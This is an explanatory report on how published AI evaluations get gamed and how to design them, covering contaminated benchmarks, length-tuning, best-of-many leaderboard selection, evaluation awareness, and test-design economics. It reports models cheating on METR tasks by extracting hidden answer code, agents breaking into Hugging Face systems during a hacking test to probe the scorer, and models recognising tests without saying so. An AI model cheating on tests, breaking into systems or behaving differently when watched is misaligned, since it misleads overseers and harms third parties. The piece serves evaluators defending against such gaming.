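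An issuer could first test a preparing team's skill by asking it to attack an evaluation that others have already beaten, such as an old benchmark with a known scoring flaw that the team hasn't heard about. If the team can't break that one, its failure to break a new evaluation is only weak evidence that the new one is sound. The issuer should also check which attacks the rules prohibited. In the sandbagging game, the preparing team was not allowed to train its models specifically to fool methods that inspect internal activity, such as probes. Even if the probes had caught everything, that result would not have shown that they work against a developer who trains models to fool them.

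The number of different flawed models matters as well. To claim with 95% confidence that an evaluation catches at least 90% of flawed models of a given kind, auditors would have to catch 29 in a row. Twenty-nine models made with the same recipe wouldn't be enough because they aren't independent trials, just as a hundred versions of one prompt aren't.

If even one flawed model passes, that disproves the claim that the evaluation always catches the flaw. The evaluation can still be useful, because a test that misses one flawed model in ten can greatly change the odds that a model is flawed, provided it rarely flags sound ones. After fixing the weakness, evaluators need to test the evaluation again with new flawed models and auditors who haven't seen the old ones.

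If the preparing team was skilled, had time and knew the protocol, its failure supports a claim about the kinds of flaws it tried to hide, and the issuer can use the measured q₁ for those flaws. If the team made only a small effort, q₁ remains unknown for flaws that take more work to hide, and the issuer shouldn't count a pass as evidence that they are absent.

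## How is a published evaluation gamed?

A developer can game an evaluation by accident, while a team hired to get a flawed model past it does so on purpose. Publishing the evaluation makes both more likely. The risk depends on what outsiders can learn from the published material, such as the questions, the scoring method, or what a test looks like to the system taking it.

### Training on the questions

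A model trained on a question and its answer can recall the answer instead of working it out. To exploit this, a developer needs the questions, close copies of them, or the source they came from. Developers train on huge amounts of public text, so they may well include this material unintentionally.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and small programs called tests check it. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped quoting its scores in February 2026 because it had found two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

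Defective tests lower scores by rejecting correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

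OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, and defective tests are a common reason for failure, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A perfect programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 84% if they failed all 82. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for honest progress.

The other problem was exposure to the test material in training, which raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to check whether they knew details that nobody had given them. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a problem's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show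 how many points that added to their scores.

Exposure also helps a model pass a defective test, because the model may have memorized the detail that the description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model without that exposure would probably have failed. Near the top of the scale, higher scores therefore increasingly measured exposure. Repairing the tests would not undo the models' exposure to the problems, and new problems could still come with bad tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

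A model that has seen an answer might have solved the problem without it. In a revised system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 more cases in which the model had reached answers by unintended means on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of the 11, so its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

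### Tuning to the scorer

A developer who has never seen the questions can still raise a model's score by exploiting how answers are marked. Zheng and colleagues' null model, which gave every question the same irrelevant answer, was an extreme case. A more ordinary method is to make answers longer. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, a longer answer has more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warns that developers can use long answers to raise such scores without making a model safer or more useful.

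To correct for this, OpenAI deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The correction changes which model looks better:

| Model | Average answer length (characters) | HealthBench score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

These figures are not evidence that OpenAI lengthened GPT-5.1's answers to raise its score, and some of the extra text may have helped patients. But a developer could have gained several points on the unadjusted scale by training for length alone. The correction for length is also public, so a developer could instead train a model to leave out anything that earns fewer points than the correction deducts for its length.

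### Submitting the best of many

A developer that can take a test repeatedly and publish only the best result can raise its score without knowing anything about the questions or the scorer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and which rates each model from the votes. A few companies had been testing many versions in private and publishing only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the months leading up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

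Suppose that ten versions are equally good, and that each one's measured rating is its true rating plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that all ten errors are below xσ is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the largest error is therefore

σ ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54σ

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. A developer who publishes the best of the ten should expect its rating to be about 1.54 standard deviations too high, although no version is better than the others.

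Singh and colleagues measured the noise by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the expected advantage would be:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess, in rating points |
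|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

In its reply, Arena, which runs the site, said that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error and differed only by chance. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from chance differences by publishing only the higher rating. Here, publishing only the 1069 rating would have placed the model above four others that outranked its identical copy.

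Arena's stronger objection was to the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the advantage, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on a spread they had chosen. (Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.) Arena calculated that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points once there are 3,000 votes. That fits the formula if the standard deviation is about 5 points, which is plausible because noise shrinks as votes accumulate. The two sides disagree about how large the bias is and how long it lasts, but both calculate that it exists.

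Arena also argued that the bias fades as visitors cast new votes. If the rating behaves like an average of all votes, a bias acquired over 2,000 votes halves after 2,000 new votes and falls to a tenth after 18,000. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. By this calculation, about half the bias could remain when Arena removed the label. Arena could remove the bias immediately by rating the released model only on votes cast after the developer had chosen it. The bias never fades in a benchmark that runs once on a fixed set of questions, because there are no new votes.

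Real versions usually differ in quality, so a developer who picks the highest-rated one will tend to pick a better model. Arena considers this a benefit of the site. If the versions' true ratings vary about as much as the noise, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality.

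Picking the best of several similar versions gains less when they all answer the same questions, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions may be equivalent to only 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. The figures in the table are therefore too high for most fixed benchmarks. Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard and found that the gap between the two models was too small to be statistically convincing in 391 of them, even assuming no selection.

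Selection can do more damage when the result is a pass or a fail. If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems, a developer who commissions an independent campaign against each of ten unsafe versions has a 65% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The developer can then release that version and truthfully report that a strong team failed to break it. Related versions share flaws, so the real chance would probably be lower. But an issuer can't calculate how much a failed attack should lower the odds that a system is unsafe without knowing how many campaigns the developer ran, including those against abandoned versions.

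### Behaving well only during the test

A system can also pass by detecting the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in the United States, where regulators published the exact schedule of speeds that a car follows on a laboratory test stand. The cars' software ran the emission controls fully only when it recognised signs of the test, such as that schedule and a steering wheel that nobody was turning. The cars would therefore have kept passing however often the laboratory test was repeated. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

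Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether each came from a test. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best.

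Those scores don't show whether a model would think about being tested if nobody asked, or whether it would act on that thought. They may also partly reflect writing style. In one experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues adjusted their results for this.

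Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for unprompted awareness of being tested. OpenAI searches for "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, particularly on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI suggests treating results that involve metagaming much like results from a test the model saw in training, although metagaming is sometimes harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did.

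Reading a model's reasoning probably misses most cases in which it suspects a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. There were clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns, but the model put it into words in only 1.1%, so someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs. Anthropic again found significant awareness in the later Mythos 5, which the model didn't always express.

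The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, on the blog thezvi, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity associated with suspecting a test. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator. Real users might therefore get more harmful help than Anthropic's tests suggested. But suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would offer the same protection in real use. Anthropic also found only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8.

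Studies outside the companies have found broadly similar results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

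The evaluator's caution can be reasonable even if average effects are small, because a certificate might concern behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand conversations, and a change in something that rare could disappear in an average over many tests. However, none of these measurements showed a model switching its behaviour as completely as Volkswagen's software did.

The nearest equivalent to a road test is OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the last reply in real past conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never showed metagaming in this simulation. The method works less well for coding agents, because OpenAI has to simulate the tools they use. When asked to pick the real record from a pair, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Past conversations also contain few expert attackers, so the method can support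 a claim about ordinary use but provides little evidence about the worst case.

### Narrowing the system until it passes

A developer who knows a test's boundaries can restrict the system just enough to pass. On a test of dangerous knowledge, for example, a model can lower its score by refusing to answer. OpenAI gives its models 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, and treats the experts' score of 80% as a warning threshold. GPT-5.4 scored below the threshold, at 65%, when refusals counted as wrong answers, and above it, at 83.8%, when they counted as right ones.

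The model's knowledge presumably lies between the two figures, since it might have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in the scores it reports, to avoid underestimating its models. A company that wanted a reassuring result could report only the lower figure, although someone who got past the refusals could still use all of the model's knowledge. Testers can reduce this problem by testing a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave outside evaluators a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the normal one.

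A developer can pass a test of refusals by making the model refuse nearly everything. Anthropic's first classifiers had a clean record partly for this reason. If customers receive the same over-cautious system, its resistance to jailbreaks is real, and a certificate could accurately describe it. The developer is gaming the test if it restricts only the topics testers ask about, or loosens the restrictions after passing. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that companies offered customers the same version it rated.

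### When the model cheats

A model may look for flaws in a test without its developer's encouragement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

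The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the results from the three scoring methods robust. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for skills that the tasks weren't meant to test. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most to the estimate. To find out what the model could do honestly, testers would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again, as Anthropic did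 with the leaked BrowseComp answers. Even then, the result could depend on the wording of the instructions, which METR believes influences how often models cheat.

The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to find the answers. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check.

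Hiding the answers would therefore not have removed the apparent main motive for the attack. The agents were targeting the scorer described in the paper, but OpenAI was running a different one. METR's account has some uncertainties, because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often wrong.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports obvious cheating would probably notice worse. METR would worry more about a future model that appeared to cheat much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A report of no cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't cheat, unless the monitors would probably have caught it.

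### Telling gaming from improvement

Preparing for a public test can be a good way to improve. A learner who practises parking because the examiner will ask for it still learns to park. A developer who trains a model to resist published jailbreaks makes it safer against anyone who copies them from the internet. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, works on a fix and tests again. If a public test covers most of what matters, developers ought to train for it, and a rule against doing so would leave known faults unfixed.

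Arena makes a similar case for its own site, arguing that any substantial gain in rating has to come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is more persuasive for a site where new visitors keep asking their own questions than for a fixed set of questions, where a developer can improve a model on those questions without improving it on much else.

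Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and doesn't represent the site. Whether the training counts as gaming depends on the claim that the score is used to support. The models may really have become better at answering the kind of question that Arena's visitors ask, but the gain wouldn't show that they had become better in general.

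Testers can tell gaming from real improvement by changing the part of the test that the developer could have targeted, while still measuring the same property. A real improvement should remain after the change, but a gain from gaming should shrink or disappear.

| Suspected route | What testers change | Result that suggests gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | They write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | The score drops, but not for models that never saw the old questions |
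| Tuning to the scorer | Experts mark the same answers without using the old scorer | The experts see no improvement |
| Submitting the best of many | They retest the chosen version on fresh data | The score falls by about as much as the selection formula predicts |
| Recognising the test | They place the same requests in realistic use | The system behaves worse |
| Narrowing the system | They try neighbouring requests on the version customers receive | It fails just outside the tested topics, or refuses harmless requests |

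OpenAI's prompt injection results show that improvement on known attacks can carry over to others, but not how far. The score for resisting a set of known attacks rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That alone could mean the model had only learned to resist those attacks, but the score on stronger attacks aimed at different tools also rose, from 0.423 to 0.910, so at least some of the improvement carried over. The stronger attacks had largely the same format, however, and an attacker who uses a different one might still get through.

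## Which parts of an evaluation should be public?

An evaluator could make gaming much harder by keeping the entire evaluation secret, but outsiders would then have to take the results on trust. Cipher designers face a similar choice. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret value used to scramble a particular set of messages. A widely used method will probably leak and is slow to replace, but users can change a leaked key in minutes. Publishing the method also lets other experts look for mistakes in it.

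The "key" of an evaluation would be a part that helps a developer cheat if it leaks, but that the evaluator can easily replace. Individual questions fit this description best, since an evaluator can usually write more of the same kind. The scorer makes a poor key, because new questions can't fix a weakness in it like the one Zheng and colleagues exploited with their null model.

Secret test questions are harder to protect than cipher keys. A good key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, but making a particular weapon may involve only a few dozen important steps, so a developer who knows the topic can guess many of the questions. Each use of a question also reveals it to the system under test, whereas a key can protect many messages and stay secret.

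### What critics and gamers learn

| Part | What critics can do once it is public | What a developer could do to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Judge whether the test could have found the flaw, and repeat it | Train the system to recognise test conditions |
| Threat model | Object that it omits a likely attacker or harm | Ignore everything outside it |
| Questions | Find errors and unrepresentative topics | Train on them, or block only them |
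| Scorer | Measure its mistakes on answers of known quality | Produce answers that exploit those mistakes |
| Pass mark | Argue that it is too lenient, and notice if it moves | Do just enough to reach it |
| Results | Check the arithmetic and the conclusion | Work out the hidden answers from repeated scores |

Evaluators have little reason to hide the threat model, which lists the attackers a system is expected to withstand. A developer who defends against every attacker on the list is doing what the evaluator wants, and critics can't point out what is missing from a list they haven't seen. The pass mark should also be public before testing starts. Developers who know the mark may aim for the bare minimum, but an evaluator who keeps it secret could set it after seeing who would fail.

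The method can be public while some details of each test vary. For example, to make cheating like Volkswagen's harder, regulators could have published the rules for generating a schedule of speeds and then drawn a new schedule for each car.

Kaur proposes that when a red team finds nothing, developers should report figures including the number of independent trials and what counted as one, the number of harmful answers, the correlation between related prompts, and how often the same procedure succeeded against a model known to have the flaw. These figures would not reveal any questions. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. Publishing marks for each question is riskier, because a developer could see which hidden answers the system got right.

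### When announcing the questions helps

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares telling students what an exam will cover to telling drivers where the police are. Drivers who know will slow down there and perhaps nowhere else. Drivers who don't know may slow down everywhere, or decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter. Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how hard it is for students to learn and how expensive it is to monitor them, and that examiners should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard.

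A made-up example shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a developer could fix 100 weaknesses for $1 million each, and a regulator has time to test for 20 of them and fines the developer for each one it finds. If the fine is $3 million and the regulator announces which 20 it will test for, the developer fixes those 20. If the regulator picks 20 at random and keeps them secret, each weakness has a one-in-five chance of being tested for, so the expected fine for leaving it unfixed is $600,000 and the developer fixes nothing. If the fine is $10 million, the expected fine under secret testing is $2 million, and the developer fixes all 100. Announcing the 20 would still get only those 20 fixed.

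The regulator can do better with the smaller fine by announcing a shortlist of 50 weaknesses and testing 20 of them, chosen in secret. The expected fine for leaving any one of the 50 unfixed is then $1.2 million, which is enough to get them all fixed. An evaluator whose results have only mild consequences should therefore announce a fairly narrow list of what it might test, while an evaluator that can block a product's release can keep its list broad. In both cases, keeping the final selection secret helps.

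The example assumes that the weaknesses are equally serious and that the test always finds the ones it looks for. It also assumes that the developer can't fake a fix, but developers often can.

### Setting a pass mark when developers can cheat

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how a regulator should design a test when the subject can secretly alter what goes into it, as when carmakers cheat on emissions tests or banks misreport their holdings. In their model, the regulator wants to approve only subjects that meet a baseline standard, while the subject wants approval whatever its true quality. The regulator commits to the test in advance, and the subject knows how it works. Faking costs more the further the faked quality is from the true one, but faking in one step never costs more than reaching the same faked quality in two.

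In one of the paper's illustrations, quality ranges evenly from −3 to 2, and the regulator wants to approve every system at 0 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer. Making a system look better by a distance d costs the developer γd/(1 + d), where γ sets how expensive faking is. If γ is 2, the regulator should set the pass mark at 1 instead of 0. A developer whose system has a true quality of 0.5 can fake the remaining distance for 0.67, which is worth paying. A developer whose system is at −0.5 would have to pay 1.2 for an approval worth only 1, so it doesn't try. As a result, only the systems that meet the real standard pass, and all of them do.

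If faking is cheaper, even the highest possible pass mark can't separate the good systems from the bad ones this neatly. The formula gives these results:

| Cost of faking (γ) | Best pass mark | Chance of approval at quality 0.5 | Chance of approval at quality −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 7% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 9% |
| 0 | None is useful | 0% | 0% |

The regulator deliberately gives a system at −0.5 a 7% chance of approval if it doesn't cheat, which removes the incentive to fake. When γ is 1.3, the system could otherwise gain 0.07 by faking a perfect score, even after losing 0.93 in the process. If systems can fake scores without losing anything, the test provides no information, and the regulator in this example rejects them all because the average system is below the standard.

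Few regulators could defend approving a known bad system by lottery, and they seldom know how hard it is to cheat. The best test also requires some good systems to cheat, which is awkward. Raising the pass mark to allow for some inflation is practical, but it works only while scores are hard to fake. A developer that has the questions and answers to a knowledge test may need only a brief training run to fake a high score, so an evaluator can make faking harder by hiding the questions.

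Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a regulator that can see how much a subject has faked. The regulator can discount suspicious results, so the test can be informative even if faking takes no effort. Comparing an AI system's scores on old and new questions might provide some of this information.

### The dispute over bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has recently had to decide how much to publish about its annual stress test, which checks whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. The Fed invents a scenario, uses its own models to project each bank's losses, and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. The scenario is like the questions in an AI evaluation, and the models are like the scorer.

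The largest banks had wanted more openness for years. Hintze (2026) reports that a 2024 lawsuit alleged that the stress test models were opaque and produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited comments on its models, how it designs scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* explains that the documentation covered the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and that the Fed proposed to consult the public before making any material change to the models.

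Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the Fed's stress tests had lacked transparency and "any meaningful appeals process" (Volkova, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). A bank can hardly appeal an error in a model it has never seen. Volkova also reports the opposing worry that banks that know the models could "game the result" to lower their capital requirements.

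Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the plan. According to Hintze, he feared that the models would become hard to change, that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, and that they would adjust their balance sheets for the test. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that a governor conceded that publishing the scenarios early could also lead banks to adjust their balance sheets.

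In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the capital requirements that depend on the test. The freeze was to last until 2027, when the Fed could use models that took public comments into account. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and that the Fed will count the more damaging one. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. Barr dissented again, warning that the test would be significantly weaker and lack credibility.

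The Fed expects the changes to reduce year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging results over two years could achieve that alone. The change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, so if results vary independently from year to year, the typical swing halves. The Fed could therefore have addressed much of the complaint about volatility without publishing its models. The stronger argument for publishing them is that banks can now find and challenge errors.

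It is too early to say whether Barr was right about gaming, because the models adopted in September will first be used in the 2027 test. Even if banks do little gaming, AI developers might do more. A bank that rearranges its assets to suit the Fed's models has to buy and sell investments, which costs money and leaves records that supervisors can inspect. Training an AI system on leaked questions may cost little and leave no obvious trace. But an AI evaluator can publish the scorer and keep the questions secret, an option the Fed gave up when it opened its scenarios to comment.

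### How hidden questions wear out

Secret questions can lose their value even if nobody leaks them, because every published score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions, and anyone can submit an answer sheet and learn its score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random sheets. By luck, a typical sheet scores about 1.3 percentage points above or below 50%. The guesser then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average across all 100 sheets to about 51.3%.

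The guesser now combines them by choosing the majority answer to each question. On average, about 51.3 of the 100 sheets are right about a given question, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. In general, for k sheets and n questions, the expected score is approximately

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random sheets submitted | Score on 1,000 hidden questions | Score on 10,000 hidden questions |
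|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

On new questions, the guesser would still score 50%. A more systematic cheat could learn all 1,000 answers in about 1,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tested a version of the majority attack that discards answer sheets that scored below half instead of reversing them. They ran it on the scoring system of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Of 12,000 made-up answers, 4,000 determined the public score. The attack made the public score look much better than chance, while the true score on the other 8,000 stayed at about half.

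Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A guesser can't tell whether most sheets were slightly good or slightly bad. Even with no margin, only about five of 100 random sheets would be expected to set a new record, so the guesser would have little to combine. When Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder, the attack produced only a small bias.

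They also prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas the attack can raise the error on an ordinary leaderboard in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter, but multiplies the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard with enough questions by ten.

The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the error stays at a given level only if the number of hidden questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that tests many versions of a model under different names would create the same problem, unless the evaluator treats all the names as one participant.

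Real contestants seem to overfit to the hidden questions much less than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little of this overfitting in most of the many Kaggle contests they studied. Blum and Hardt had found little in the one contest they examined, which had 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. In that contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the hidden questions only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

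Kaggle's contestants also have little reason to attack the public score, because a separate set of answers decides who wins. An AI developer that can advertise its score on the hidden questions has more to gain from an attack. The Kaggle evidence is therefore reassuring about accidental overfitting, but less so about deliberate cheating. Evaluators can guard against both by saving some questions for a single final test, as Kaggle does.

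### Who gets to see the questions

The Ladder limits what developers learn from scores, but testing a commercial AI model usually reveals the questions to its developer. Unless the evaluator has its own copy of the model, it has to send each question to the developer's computers. The developer could save the questions, pay experts to answer them and train the next model on the answers. A contract can forbid this, but a violation would be hard to detect.

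ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, deals with this by dividing its puzzles into groups. It publishes some for practice. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which inevitably reaches the developers' servers, and reserves a private set for contest entries that run without internet access. The best-protected puzzles therefore can't be used to test models that run only on their developers' servers.

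FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raised concern because OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see much of the set, while Epoch AI kept most of it from the public. Epoch withheld part of the material from OpenAI as a check. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, a rival could reasonably object to a comparison in which only one competitor had seen some of the questions.

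The industry consortium MLCommons publishes practice prompts for AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, but grades systems on hidden prompts. MLCommons can then do a simple check for gaming by comparing a system's results on the two sets.

Evaluators can keep hidden questions useful for longer by drawing a random sample for each test. If the pool has 10,000 questions and each test uses 500, a developer who saves every question from one test would recognise only about 25 in the next. But after ten tests the developer would have seen about 40% of the pool, so the evaluator still has to add new questions. Comparing scores on 500 old and 500 new questions could also reveal a large leak. But for a system that answers about 80% correctly, the margin of error on the difference is roughly five percentage points, so a small leak could easily go unnoticed.

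### Checking a test that nobody can see

Hidden questions can be wrong, and outsiders can't correct them or check whether they represent the risks that the evaluator claims to measure. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Real attacks may also look unlike ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the test prompts represent them poorly. But if both sets had been secret, outsiders couldn't have made the comparison.

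Delayed release lets critics inspect the questions after the evaluator has stopped using them. But AI developers replace their models quickly, so the certified system may be gone before anyone discovers that its test was defective. An evaluator could shorten the delay by publishing a random fifth of its questions after each round and replacing them. Some material should never become public, however. A good set of questions and model answers about biological weapons might help someone build one.

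For such material, Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the questions and control access to them. These bodies can let outside experts check a random sample of the questions without publishing them. If the experts find no defects in a sample of 60, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 5% of all the questions are defective. If 16% of the questions were defective, roughly the rate OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, a random sample of 20 would have a 97% chance of including at least one defective question, although reviewers would still have to recognise it.

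The custodian has to be independent of both the developers and the evaluator. A custodian that depends on developers' fees may be reluctant to investigate a leak, and an evaluator that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Outsiders could judge these risks without seeing the questions if there were a public record of who paid for them, who has seen them, and when.

Cryptography lets anyone check whether an evaluator changed the test after seeing the results, without having to trust the evaluator on that point. Before testing, the evaluator puts the questions, answers and scoring rules in a file, adds a long random number, and runs a standard program that turns the file into a short string of characters called a hash. It publishes only the hash. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches, because finding a different file with the same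 hash is practically impossible. Without the random number, someone who knew the questions to a 20-question yes-or-no test could work out the answers by trying the 1,048,576 possible sets until one produced the published hash.

If the evaluator hashes each question separately, it can release some questions and keep the rest hidden. It can also commit to the whole pool and then let a public lottery draw decide which questions to use, so it can't choose ones that favour a particular developer.

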